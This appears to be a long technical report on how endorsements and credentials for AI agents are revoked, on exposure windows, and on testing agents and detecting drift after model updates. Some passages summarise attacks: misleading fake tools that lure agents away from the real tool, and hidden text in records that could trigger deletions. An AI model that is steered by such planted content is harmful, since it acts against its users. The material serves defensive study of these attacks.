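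The protection depends on how many of those positions are in use. In June 2025, Manu Sporny, one of the standard's editors, discussed two ways it can fail. A dishonest issuer could create a full-length list with only one active credential, so that every download would concern that credential. The number of active credentials could also shrink if some expire much sooner than others, a problem that Sporny acknowledged the privacy section did not cover. Agent endorsements could also be poorly protected because there are few of them. If a laboratory has endorsed 40 agents, a download could concern any of only those 40, however many unused positions the laboratory adds to the list.

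### Expiry without renewal

An endorser that issues short-lived tokens can withdraw an endorsement by declining to renew the agent's token. Shortly before a token expires, the agent requests a new one from the endorser's server. The server checks that the endorsement still stands before signing a token with a later expiry time. If the endorser has withdrawn the endorsement, the server refuses, and relying parties stop accepting the old token when it expires. To check a token, relying parties need only an accurate clock and the endorser's public key. A "heartbeat", where an agent has to keep checking in to stay authorized, works on the same principle.

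If $N$ agents each renew once every $T$ seconds, the server handles $N/T$ renewals a second. For 10,000 agents on five-minute tokens:

$$\frac{10{,}000}{300} \approx 33 \text{ renewals a second}$$

That is a hundredth of the load from live queries at 20 calls a minute, and one server could sign that many tokens. With one-hour tokens, the figure drops to about three a second. Dependence on the server is probably a bigger problem than the computing. If the server goes down for more than five minutes, all 10,000 agents lose their endorsements, including those that are working perfectly. Singla's April version gave ordinary tokens 3,600 seconds and sensitive ones 300, so only agents doing sensitive work would have been affected by such a short outage.

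When one agent delegates work to another under Yakung's draft, the child agent's token can't outlive the parent's, but this limit alone doesn't end the child's token early if the parent's is revoked. Suppose both tokens run until 6 p.m. and the issuer revokes the parent's at noon. A relying party that checks only the signature and expiry time will still accept the child's token until 6 p.m. Yakung is therefore wrong to say that revoking the parent effectively expires all its descendants even without a lookup. The descendants are withdrawn early because the draft also requires relying parties to look tokens up in a store of revocations, and revoking a token adds all its descendants to that store.

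### Pushed events

With pushed events, relying parties subscribe and the endorser sends each of them a signed message when it revokes an endorsement, so they don't have to ask whether it is still valid.

In Singla's design, a subscriber gives the registry a web address for messages. The April version required the registry to deliver each message within 5 seconds. The June version requires it only to begin its first attempt within that time, which is more realistic because a registry can't control whether a subscriber's server is working. If an attempt fails, the registry must retry at least three times, waiting 1, 2 and then 4 seconds. Each attempt times out after 5 seconds, so if all the earlier attempts time out, the third retry may not begin until about 27 seconds after the revocation. After three failures in a row, the registry marks the subscription as degraded, and the subscriber must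 go back to lists or live queries.

A subscriber that has lost its connection may not know that its subscription is degraded, because it cannot tell a missed message from no news. It would have to check the subscription with the registry from time to time, which the draft allows. Pushed events are also less private than a shared list, because the endorser must know who the relying parties are. They work best as a faster supplement to another mechanism, which is how Singla uses them.

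### Attestations that end with the work

A fixed expiry time suits some tasks poorly. A five-minute token can expire before an approval step is complete, or remain valid for 290 seconds after an agent finishes a ten-second task.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that turns each user request into a certificate with narrow limits. The certificate can expire after a set period or at a set point in the conversation (a "time or turn boundary"). In the full design, it is valid only for one user, session, policy version and tool registry version, though the prototype does not yet include all of these bindings. If the certificate is missing or has expired, the gateway refuses the call or asks for clarification rather than falling back on the agent's broader permissions.

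Longer jobs are split into steps. For example, a user might ask an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves. The first certificate allows only reading and summarizing. The gateway issues another for deletion only after the user has picked a record, so text hidden in a record can't trigger a deletion during the search step.

A certificate can be too broad even before it expires. In 306 end-to-end trials, Zhu and Wang's combined system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted unsafe proposals as drafts at rates of 9% to 27%. They identify imprecise certificates as the main remaining problem, and shorter lifetimes would not fix it.

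A task limit can be as tight as a single action. In Singla's draft, each token covers one approved step of a workflow and is valid for 300 seconds at one named recipient. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT about its own payment system, describes a credential that authorizes one exact transaction. The credential contains a hash of the payee, amount and other details, and the payment system uses it up when the payment goes through.

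These are all permissions, but a capability endorsement could also be limited by a count. The laboratory started the invoice agent with an empty memory. If it tested the agent in sessions of 50 invoices, it has no evidence about how the agent handles the 400th invoice in a session, when its memory may contain confusing material from the first 399. The endorsement could then cover only the first 50 invoices after each memory reset. A tool gateway would have to keep the count, because the agent could miscount or restart from zero.

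### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window runs from the decision to withdraw an endorsement until the last relying party stops accepting it. It has three parts:

$$W = t_{\text{publish}} + t_{\text{deliver}} + t_{\text{cache}}$$

Here $t_{\text{publish}}$ is the time the endorser takes to put its decision into effect, for example by signing a new list. $t_{\text{deliver}}$ is the time the news takes to reach the relying party's source of information, and $t_{\text{cache}}$ is how long the relying party keeps using an older list, answer or token. An agent that makes $r$ calls a minute can make up to $rW$ calls in the window of $W$ minutes. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests a budget of the same form, multiplying the rate of operations by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delivery delay.

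The following table uses 20 calls a minute and counts only the delay shown.

| Mechanism | Longest delay | Calls after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Status list cached for a day | 24 hours | 28,800 |
| One-hour token | 60 minutes | 1,200 |
| Status list cached for 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 300 |
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 100 |
| Live query to a replica that is 45 seconds behind | 45 seconds | 15 |
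| Pushed event that arrives on the third retry | About 27 seconds | 9 |

These are upper limits. If relying parties download the daily list at times spread evenly through the day, they will use an outdated copy for an average of 12 hours, or 14,400 calls.

Other delays matter more when caching periods are shorter. If the laboratory's decision takes ten minutes to reach the server that issues five-minute tokens, the agent can renew its token just before the decision arrives and keep using it until almost 15 minutes after the decision was made. That allows up to 300 calls instead of 100. For a list cached for a day, the same ten-minute delay would add less than 1% to the number of calls.

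How often the relying party checks also matters. A customer might check the endorsement only once, at the start of a batch of 500 invoices, and let the batch finish. A pushed event that arrives during the batch has no effect unless the customer's software can stop the work.

The window leaves out the time before anyone knows that something is wrong. Suppose the agent's supplier changes its model on 1 June, error rates rise at once, and the laboratory confirms the problem on 15 June. At 20 calls a minute, the agent has made 403,200 calls in those two weeks. A list cached for a day could allow another 28,800, for a total of 432,000. Replacing it with a five-minute token would avoid at most 28,700 of these calls, or about 7%. Faster revocation helps much more when the endorser learns of the problem quickly, such as when an operator reports a stolen key within minutes. If accuracy declines gradually,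 the laboratory would probably do better to spend its money on more frequent testing.

### When the status cannot be checked

Sometimes a relying party can't check an endorsement's current status because the endorser's server is down or the network has failed. It must then either refuse the agent (failing closed) or accept it based on old information (failing open).

An agent that makes 20 calls a minute would make 2,400 calls during a two-hour outage of the service that confirms endorsements are still valid. A relying party that fails closed blocks all of them, even though the agent's endorsement is probably still good. One that fails open lets them all through, even if the agent lost its endorsement just before the outage.

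Let $p$ be the probability that the endorser has withdrawn the endorsement since the last successful check, $L$ the loss from accepting an agent that should no longer have it, and $D$ the cost of delaying one that should. Refusing is then the better choice if

$$pL > (1-p)D$$

If $p$ is one in 1,000 and the possible loss on a payment is $50,000, holding the payment makes sense if the delay would cost less than about $50. $L$ is much smaller when the agent is reading an invoice that a clerk will check anyway, so the customer might reasonably let the agent continue.

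The calculation changes if the outage is deliberate. If relying parties fail open, an attacker with a withdrawn endorsement has good reason to block the status server, so an outage is some evidence that $p$ has gone up. If relying parties fail closed, an attacker who wants to cause disruption can stop every agent the laboratory has endorsed by taking down one server. Web browsers have long faced the same dilemma with websites' certificates.

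Singla's draft fails closed, rejecting an endorsement when its revocation status cannot be checked, whether the check uses a list or a live query. Clawdentity's *Revocation Model*, the documentation of a small agent-identity project, lets operators choose whether to fail open or closed, but an operator may be tempted to switch to failing open after an outage and never switch back.

Blackburn and colleagues accept a cached status only up to a maximum age, which is the shorter of two limits, one for the transaction's risk level and one from the organization's policy. A small, reversible payment to a known payee can go ahead on a cached status, but a large or irreversible one needs a live check. If the status is too old, the system holds the payment, sends it for review or refuses it. This seems the most sensible of the three approaches, and it would suit the invoice agent. During an outage,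 the agent could keep reading invoices and mark its entries as provisional, while the payment system held the money until the laboratory's server came back.

### The NANDA index and "sub-second revocation"

The NANDA index, a proposed directory of agents, answers each lookup with a small signed record that points to a longer document containing the agent's capabilities, credentials and network addresses. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) lists sub-second revocation among five "concrete guarantees" of the design and says that credentials lasting less than five minutes "allow sub-second revocation".

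Expiry alone isn't a practical way to withdraw an endorsement in under a second. If the issuer signs a five-minute credential and withdraws the endorsement a second later, a relying party that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the credential for another 4 minutes and 59 seconds. The agent could make nearly 100 calls in that time. To cut the delay to under a second, each credential would have to last less than a second, and 10,000 agents would need more than 10,000 renewals a second.

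For revocation to take effect in under a second, the issuer would have to record the withdrawal and copy it to all its status servers within a fraction of a second. Relying parties would have to query one of those servers before every action, without reusing earlier answers, and refuse to act if no answer came. The issuer could push revocation events to relying parties instead, but only if the events reliably arrived within a second and any relying party that lost its connection noticed immediately and stopped acting.

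Raskar and colleagues say that issuers publish revocation lists, that clients query them during an interaction, and that revocation through status lists takes under one second. That target is not unreasonable, since a query between continents takes well under a second. But their paper reports no measurements of revocation and leaves the formal revocation protocols to future work, so the figure is better understood as a design goal than as a guarantee.

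Other parts of the design could delay the effect of a revocation. The sample index record has a cache time of one hour, and the paper recommends storing the longer documents on servers close to users to speed up lookups. Revocation can still be fast if relying parties also make a live status check, but a relying party that trusts its stored copy could be an hour or more behind. The sample certification for a translation agent lasts a year, from March 2025 to March 2026. Salesforce is both the issuer and the agent's provider, so the certification is not a third-party endorsement.

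Sending the issuer a live query before every action would also conflict with another of the five guarantees, that organizations can look up agents without revealing who is asking. Routing queries through an intermediary would limit what they reveal but add delay. The paper puts the extra delay for private lookups at 30 to 60 milliseconds, which would still fit within a second.

### Agents built from endorsed parts

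An agent may depend on components or other agents that have their own endorsements. When one of these loses its endorsement, the simplest rule is to withdraw the endorsement of everything that uses it, but that would often be broader than necessary.

Liu and colleagues study a similar problem with permissions. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent have each authorized the same document agent, which has authorized a translation agent. The scheduling agent then withdraws its authorization. If the system revokes everything downstream, the document and translation agents both stop, although the billing agent has not withdrawn its authorization. Revocation can also reach too few agents when a chain crosses company boundaries, because a company that revokes only the agents in its own records may miss one elsewhere that depended entirely on the withdrawn link.

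VERA sets five requirements for withdrawing a single link:

1. The withdrawal names the link itself, not an agent's whole credential or everything downstream of it.
2. An agent that still has another valid chain of authorization keeps its authority.
3. An agent with no valid chain left loses its authority, even if another company runs it.
4. A relying party can work out who is affected from signed evidence it already holds, without asking a central server.
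5. If several links go at once, the system works out their combined effect.

The second and third requirements amount to a formula. Let $G$ be the network of authorizations and $e$ the withdrawn link, and let $\text{reach}(G)$ be all the agents that a chain of valid links connects to a trusted starting point. The agents that should lose their authority are

$$T(e) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

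These are the agents that had a valid chain before the withdrawal and have none after it.

The fifth requirement is easy to overlook. If the scheduling and billing agents both withdraw, the document agent loses all authorization. But either withdrawal alone would leave it with another chain, so a system that handles the two separately and then merges the results would revoke nothing. In tests on random networks with nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals, this method missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

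Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 single withdrawals on workflows they had built in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. Revoking everything downstream picked the right set of agents in 35.7% of cases, and staying within one company's records did so in 49.0%. VERA was right every time, but only because the study used VERA's own formula to define the right answer. The workflows were also designed for the study, so the percentages show that the simple rules can fail badly, but not how often they would fail in commercial use. Working out who is affected took about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents, and checking the signed proof took about half a second. VERA does not handle notifying others of a withdrawal, so the exposure window is in addition to these times.

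The formula applies when any one authorization is enough. Liu and colleagues say that other rules are necessary if an agent needs all of its authorizations, or a minimum number of them. Many composite agents have such requirements. If the invoice agent has one component that reads invoices and another that enters the amounts, it needs both, so if either loses its endorsement, the whole agent's endorsement should at least be suspended.

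Alternatives are also harder to handle for capabilities than for permissions. Suppose the invoice agent has two readers. Reader A handles three quarters of the invoices and misreads 2% of them, while reader B handles the rest and misreads 6%. The combined error rate is 3%, within the endorsed limit of 5%. If reader A loses its endorsement and the operator sends everything to reader B, the error rate rises to 6% and the claim is false. Under VERA's rule, the agent would keep its endorsement because an endorsed reader is still available. For a capability claim, the laboratory should suspend the endorsement until it has tested the agent with reader B alone, unless it already did so in its original tests.

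An agent should sometimes keep its endorsement even though one of its components has lost one. Reader A, which the invoice agent uses, might have lost its endorsement for handwritten invoices, which the agent's endorsement doesn't cover, or its supplier might have stopped paying the laboratory's fees. A single bit in a status list can't distinguish these cases from a rise in errors, so the laboratory would have to publish which claim it withdrew and why. The invoice agent's endorsement would also have to list the component endorsements it relies on, so that a customer who sees that reader A has lost its endorsement can find out that the agent uses it.

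## What tests of an agent can support and when their results go stale

Before the laboratory signs or withdraws an endorsement, it has to decide what its test results show. An agent that misreads 2 of 200 test invoices has a 1% error rate in the test, but its rate on all the invoices it will handle could be higher or lower, because another 200 might have produced no errors or five. Any claim about the agent's error rate therefore needs a margin of error. It also needs an end date, because the agent and its work keep changing after the test.

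### From a sample to a limit on the error rate

The laboratory can calculate the margin with a Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. If the agent misreads $c$ of $k$ invoices, the upper limit on its error rate is

$$u = \frac{c + z^2/2 + z\sqrt{c(k-c)/k + z^2/4}}{k + z^2}$$

where $z$ sets the confidence level. With $z = 1.96$, the usual value for a 95% interval, 2 errors in 200 give an upper limit of about 3.6%. That supports "at most 5%" but not "at most 2%", although the agent scored 1% in the test. With only 200 invoices, even a perfect score barely supports "at most 2%", since zero errors give a limit of 1.9%. An agent that keeps making errors at a rate of 1% would need a test of about 800 invoices to support that claim.

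*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to certify that two agents mean the same thing by a word such as "harmful". Certification requires only an upper limit, so the paper uses a one-sided version, with $z = 1.645$ for 95% confidence. For the invoice agent, that gives 3.0% instead of 3.6%. People call both figures a 95% limit, so an endorsement should say which version it uses. A claim of "at most 3%" would just pass with the one-sided version and fail with the two-sided one. The calculations below use the two-sided value, 1.96.

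Good agents can also fail small tests. With 200 invoices, the agent can make at most three errors if the upper limit on its error rate is to stay below 5%. An agent with a true error rate of 3% meets the claim but would pass this test only about 15% of the time. With 1,000 invoices, it would pass about 88% of the time. The sample endorsement for the invoice agent reported 31 errors in 1,000, which gives an upper limit of 4.4%.

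The formula accounts only for chance, so it holds only if the test invoices are a random sample of the invoices the claim covers and one error doesn't make another more likely. If the 200 invoices came from ten suppliers, each with its own layout, the agent might read nine layouts perfectly and fail on the tenth. The test would then be closer to ten observations than to 200. A larger sample of the same kinds of invoice would not show how the agent handles kinds that the test left out.

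An agent could also lower its error rate by declining the hard invoices. Schoenegger and colleagues deal with a similar problem by requiring a minimum share of cases in which both agents give a definite answer. The laboratory could require the invoice agent to attempt, say, 95% of the invoices in scope.

### Certifying how agents choose tools

The invoice agent works from a fixed tool list. An agent that picks its tools from a public registry is harder to endorse, because strangers can add tools after the test. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, measured how far such tools can mislead an agent. In their usual setup, a search program narrows 300 tools to the ten that best match a request, and a language model then chooses one from the names and descriptions. Another language model writes five misleading tools and replaces them in each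 of ten rounds, based on the agent's previous choice. In nine of ten rounds, the agent passed over the real room-booking tool for a fake that was described as official but did nothing.

Yeon and colleagues use the exact Clopper-Pearson method, rather than Wilson's approximation, to calculate a 95% upper limit on the agent's success rate from 1,000 such trials. Their certificate therefore shows that an agent is no better than a certain level, but an endorser needs a lower limit on success or an upper limit on errors. A low upper limit on success could still justify refusing or withdrawing an endorsement.

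The tests covered four small open-weight models (Gemma-3 4B, Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 14B) and two collections of tools, one from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and one from OpenAPI descriptions. Without misleading tools, the models chose a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time. The ceiling on that rate fell to about 20% in the two hardest tests, one of which added attractive fake tools and the other near-copies that pushed the right tool out of the top ten.

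Part of that fall comes from the scoring, because a trial succeeds only if all ten choices are right. Results after a single round are a fairer comparison, and they still show a large drop. The ceilings for Llama-3.1 were then 50% and 55%, compared with 81% without misleading tools.

Yeon and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary tools in the OpenAPI collection, with Llama-3.1 choosing:

| Tools in the pool | Ceiling with attractive fakes | Ceiling with near-copies |
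|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 24% |
| 300 | 19% | 22% |
| 500 | 16% | 21% |
| 1,300 | 17% | 19% |

The ceilings fell by about five points as the pool grew thirteenfold, so ordinary tools did far less harm than misleading ones. Differences of two or three points between rows of the table could be due to chance. The agent failed most trials even before the pool grew, so the table is a poor guide to how much a growing pool would hurt an agent that usually succeeds.

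The certificate holds only for the pool the researchers tested. A full run took about three and a half hours on four data-center processors, so they suggest a quicker screen after each change to the pool. The screen runs only the search program, checks how much the top ten have changed, and triggers a full test if the change exceeds a threshold, which they don't specify. Their results suggest that the screen would miss some dangerous changes. Even when they ensured that a suitable tool was always in the top ten, the ceiling with attractive fakes was only 43%. A single fake changes one entry in ten, which might not trigger a full test, and the model might then choose it every time.

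### The pilot of trust certificates

A test also has to include the situations where the agent is likely to fail. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test with only English names would not have revealed the fault.

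Tuan and Sanyal propose a "trust certificate" that ties one version of an agent to its test scenarios, results and verdict. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a human's approval, and one below 80% is rejected. The certificate itself has to meet four requirements:

- The scenarios cover at least 95% of the regulatory requirements that apply.
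- The certificate is not older than a set maximum age.
- The signature covers the code, the model version and the version of the rule database behind the tests, so a change to any of them invalidates the certificate.
- The certificate is valid for no other agent.

The pilot validated none of these, as Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge. It mainly compared four ways of writing test scenarios, using 1,800 scenarios and a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements from finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. The best method gave a language model a structured database of the industry's rules. Scenarios written this way covered 48.3% of the checklist on average, about half of what the certificate requires. No agent reached the 95% pass rate for approval. The software that would run the scenarios and block rejected agents was only a proposed design.

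A test scenario can also cover a requirement without catching a fault. The researchers planted 25 faults in agents, and the scenarios from the method with the best coverage caught 40% of them when run. This was the lowest rate of the four methods, though the differences could be due to chance. An agent with a known fault could therefore pass a test that covers the requirements well.

The pilot was not very independent. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and judged the scenarios, although the researchers repeated the experiment with two other models as writers. One author designed both the rule database and the checklist, and founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The pass marks of 95% and 80% are illustrative, and nobody has compared them with incidents in real use. A single pass mark also counts all failures equally, so an agent could pass 96% of its scenarios and still fail every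 one that involved sanctions.

### Changes that should void an endorsement

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) avoids that last problem by setting floors, which are conditions an agent must meet however good its average is. The working draft, written partly at the AI benchmarking organization MLCommons, proposes a document called a Profile for each agent that a bank deploys. Each Profile is a claim that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. At the first of three levels, the bank compiles the Profile from its own records without running tests. At the second, the bank runs the tests. At the third, an independent assessor runs them, so only this level is a third-party endorsement. The Profile also mixes capability with permission, because it lists what the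 agent may and may not do.

Each Profile includes a list of changes that void it or call for partial retesting. Applied to the invoice agent, the scheme would work roughly like this:

| What changes | Treatment in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Voids the Profile if the change can alter tested behaviour | The supplier switches to a newer model |
| Instructions | Not listed by name, but changes to the harness fall under the same rule as the model | The operator tells the agent to guess unclear totals instead of flagging them |
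| Tools | New tools can void or narrow the Profile, and a riskier class of action ordinarily voids it | The agent gains a tool for making payments |
| Memory | Not listed | The agent stores a wrong rule about date formats |
| Operating domain | Expansion into a new domain voids the Profile | A customer starts sending handwritten invoices |

The draft also lists the removal of a critical control, a new owner, and new routes by which agents can delegate work to one another.

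Memory belongs on the list, but if an endorsement lapsed every time the agent's memory changed, it could expire by the second invoice the agent processed. It would be more practical to limit how much the agent can be used after a memory reset before the endorsement lapses. Testing the agent again with several months of work in its memory would help the laboratory set that limit.

The phrase "can alter tested behaviour" leaves a lot to judgment, since often the only way to find out is to run the test. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question which changes need a full evaluation and which need only a limited one. In their example of a bank's payment agent, a new model version from the vendor suspends the Profile until someone retests the agent. *Recursive Governance* (2026) has a similar rule. A new model version immediately suspends the agent until it passes a new validation, with no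 waivers for agents in the top two risk tiers. Such a strict rule seems right for an agent that makes payments, but for one that drafts internal notes, it could cause more trouble than the errors it prevents.

### How much model updates change

Suspending an agent after an update works only if someone notices the update. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses programs use to reach hosted models, hourly for more than four months. It identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because anyone can keep a fixed copy.

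Dated model names do not fully solve the problem of stale test results. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied the code OpenAI reports for the configuration behind each answer. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names, including dated ones, referred to a configuration stable enough to tie a test result to. A new configuration may perform the same, so this shows only that the tested system may no longer be the one in use.

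A laboratory could watch for such changes from outside. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an endpoint the same prompts at intervals and compares the spread of answers. In controlled trials, it detected changes of model version and of the software serving the model. An alarm would be a good reason to retest the invoice agent, though it would not show that the agent had become worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies using hosted models test updates before accepting them, which requires the supplier to keep the old version available in the meantime.

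An update can raise a model's average score while introducing new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the programming test HumanEval, the older versions solved between 43 and 125 tasks, and the newer ones failed 10 to 17 of those tasks, at least 8% in every comparison. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random variation in the output doesn't explain the losses. On a question about the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

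Losses can be larger when a prompt was written for the old model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right. A model's conduct can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

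None of these studies measured an agent doing multi-step work with tools, so they don't show how much an agent's error rate changes after an update. They do suggest that a retest should check for new errors on particular kinds of input as well as measure the overall error rate. Suppose a new model lowers the invoice agent's error rate from 3% to 2% but starts misreading invoices from one large supplier. The endorsement would still be true, but a customer who buys mainly from that supplier would be worse off.

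*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on two sets of cases, a permanent one and a fresh one in which the inputs differ from before. The permanent set shows which cases have changed, and the fresh set shows whether the agent copes with new material. It also proposes a simple measure of change:

$$D = \Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

Here $g(x)$ is the type of outcome for request $x$. The invoice agent might enter an invoice, flag it for a clerk or refuse it, and $D$ is the share of invoices for which the type of outcome differs between versions. $D$ would not change if the agent began entering wrong totals instead of right ones, so the laboratory must also score the entries. Some disagreement is normal even without an update. In a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites, the same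 version's answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when it was asked again.

### Revoking after a fresh audit

Schoenegger and colleagues' system retests each certified word on fresh examples at scheduled intervals and recalculates the upper limit on disagreement. A word loses its certification if that limit exceeds the threshold. In a simulation with six words, the researchers changed what one agent meant by a word partway through. With a fixed certified list, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Recertification removed the affected word and brought the rate back to about 2%. This shows that the rule works in an easy case, where the change is sudden and the researchers introduced it themselves.

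The same rule applies to the invoice agent. The laboratory audits it on 200 new invoices and revokes the endorsement if the upper limit on its error rate is above 5%, which happens with four or more errors. But a good agent can fail this audit by chance. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 14% chance of making at least four errors in 200 invoices. If the laboratory repeated the audit every month, that agent would have an 84% chance of losing its endorsement within a year without having become any worse. With 1,000 invoices a month, the chance would be negligible.

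The audit shows that the error rate is above 5% only if the lower end of the interval exceeds 5%, which takes at least 17 errors in 200. An upper limit above 5% isn't enough. It would be sensible to revoke the endorsement at 17 or more errors. With 4 to 16 errors the audit is inconclusive, and it would be sensible to suspend the endorsement while testing more invoices. The laboratory should fix the size of the extra sample in advance so that it can't keep testing until it gets the answer it wants.

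Schoenegger and colleagues say that fast-changing deployments may need more frequent audits, but they don't say how frequent. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a Profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. They present the month as an illustration and give no data on how fast reliability declines.

### Trust that decays with time

An endorsement with a fixed expiry date counts fully on its last day and not at all on the next. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a gradual decline instead. An agent's audited scores, which measure things like keeping to constraints under pressure, shrink according to

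$$R_{\text{eff}} = e^{-\lambda \Delta t}\,\hat{R}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the score at the last audit, $\Delta t$ is the time since then, and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. When the reduced score falls below the threshold for some kind of work, the agent must pass a new audit before doing it.

Baxi gives no value or measurement for the decay rate $\lambda$. Baxi justifies the formula by analogy with an earlier experiment in which models performed worse as their instructions were compressed, but compressing a prompt is not much like the passage of time. Baxi also writes that the decay starts slowly and then accelerates, but exponential decay is fastest at the start and then slows.

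The missing halving period matters because it determines how soon an agent needs a new audit. Take an agent that scored 0.9 for work that requires 0.8. If trust halves every six months, the agent needs a new audit after about one month. If it halves every two years, the audit can wait about four months. In practice, the formula sets an expiry date, with the modest advantage that agents that pass by a wide margin get a later one. The decayed score does not predict performance. An agent that reads 97% of invoices correctly would score 48.5% after one halving period, but there is no reason to think it would then misread about half of them.

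An exponential would make more sense as the probability that the tested configuration is still running, because the chance of no change falls exponentially if changes arrive at random at a steady rate. The 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints give a very rough rate. If each endpoint was tracked for four months, that is about 0.6 changes per endpoint per year, and the chance of no change in six months is about 75%. But most endpoints had no detected change and some had more than one, so a single rate for all suppliers would be misleading. The laboratory would do better to monitor the endpoint its agent uses.

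Baxi's second proposal, random spot audits, is more useful because it produces new evidence. An audit becomes more likely as time passes since the last one, and riskier kinds of work get more frequent audits. An operator who can't predict the date can't prepare a special version of the agent for it. Baxi leaves empirical testing of both mechanisms to future work.

### Fresh signatures and fresh evidence

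Short-lived tokens make it easy to mistake a recent signature for a recent test. If the laboratory tested the invoice agent a year ago and its server has renewed the endorsement every five minutes since, the server has signed 105,120 tokens based on that one test.

Ristea and Mavroudis split a claim about a hosted system into the claim that some configuration passed the test and the claim that the system now in use has that configuration. Renewing a signature gives new evidence for neither. Comparing hashes or using remote attestation can give new evidence for the second, but only for the parts of the system they measure. Only a new test on invoices or a checked sample of the agent's real work can give new evidence that it still reads invoices accurately, because the invoices can change even if the agent doesn't.

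An endorsement should therefore carry separate dates for the last test, the last configuration check and the signature. Renewal should update only the signature date. In Baxi's protocol, for example, only a new audit resets the elapsed time. Hsu and colleagues suggest a less strict rule in a footnote, where a Profile is automatically revoked after a set number of days unless someone reasserts or revalidates it using fresh information. Someone could reassert it after reviewing the agent's settings, without running any tests.

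Separate dates would let a customer require a signature less than five minutes old, a configuration check from the same day and a test from the past three months. The laboratory's server could enforce the three-month limit itself by refusing to renew any token based on an older test.

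## Models and laboratory tests of slow revocation

The main studies of slow revocation for AI agents concern credentials that give an agent access to something, such as a customer database. None of the studies measures how well an agent does its work. But the limits they give on how long a withdrawn credential stays usable also apply to capability endorsements, because those limits depend on clocks, counters and messages, not on the credential's content.

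Their counts of harm apply less directly to endorsements. After an authority withdraws an agent's permission, every further call is unauthorised. But if the laboratory withdraws the invoice agent's endorsement because the agent misreads 20% of invoices, the agent still reads 80% correctly. If it read 6,000 more invoices, it would misread about 1,200, which is 900 more than the endorsed limit of 5% allows.

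Withdrawing an endorsement also doesn't stop an agent unless an enforcement point makes the endorsement a condition of access. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that links the two. It recalculates an agent's authority when the assurance behind it changes, and it invalidates outdated approvals. The limits below apply to the invoice agent only if the customer has a similar system.

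### Limits set by time and by number of calls

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) treats a credential that an agent still holds after its revocation as an outdated copy of data, and applies the rules that processors use for such copies. Each processor core keeps its own copies of data, so when one core changes a value, the others may go on using the old one. Chip designers deal with this by having cores notify each other of changes, making copies expire after a set time, or making cores fetch fresh data at set points in a program.

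If the authority revokes a token just after issuing it, the limit on unauthorised calls is the exposure-window calculation again, the agent's speed $v$ times the token's lifetime $T$:

$$D_{\text{lease}} = vT$$

A one-minute token would let a person who clicks once a second take 60 actions, and an agent making 100 calls a second take 6,000.

The alternative is a call budget, where the credential is good for $n$ calls and the agent must then ask the authority for a new one. If the authority revokes the credential after the agent has made $k$ of those calls, only $n-k$ remain, and the authority will refuse the next request. The limit is therefore

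$$D_{\text{budget}} = n - k \le n$$

The agent's speed does not appear in this formula, because a faster agent only runs out sooner.

Parakhin compared four rules in a simulation of an agent that updates sales records at 100 calls per tick, the simulator's unit of time. The authority revokes the agent's credential at the start.

| Rule | Setting | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Lease (a token that expires) | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
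| Check-on-use (the agent checks its status at intervals) | Every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice | Network delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| Call budget | 50 calls | 50 |

All ten runs of each rule gave the same result because the agent makes exactly 100 calls per tick, with no randomness. The table therefore shows that the program follows the formulas, but it is not evidence about deployed systems. The 120-fold gap between the lease and the budget comes from setting the lease to 60 ticks and the budget to 50 calls. At 100 calls per tick, a token lasting half a tick would also have allowed 50 calls.

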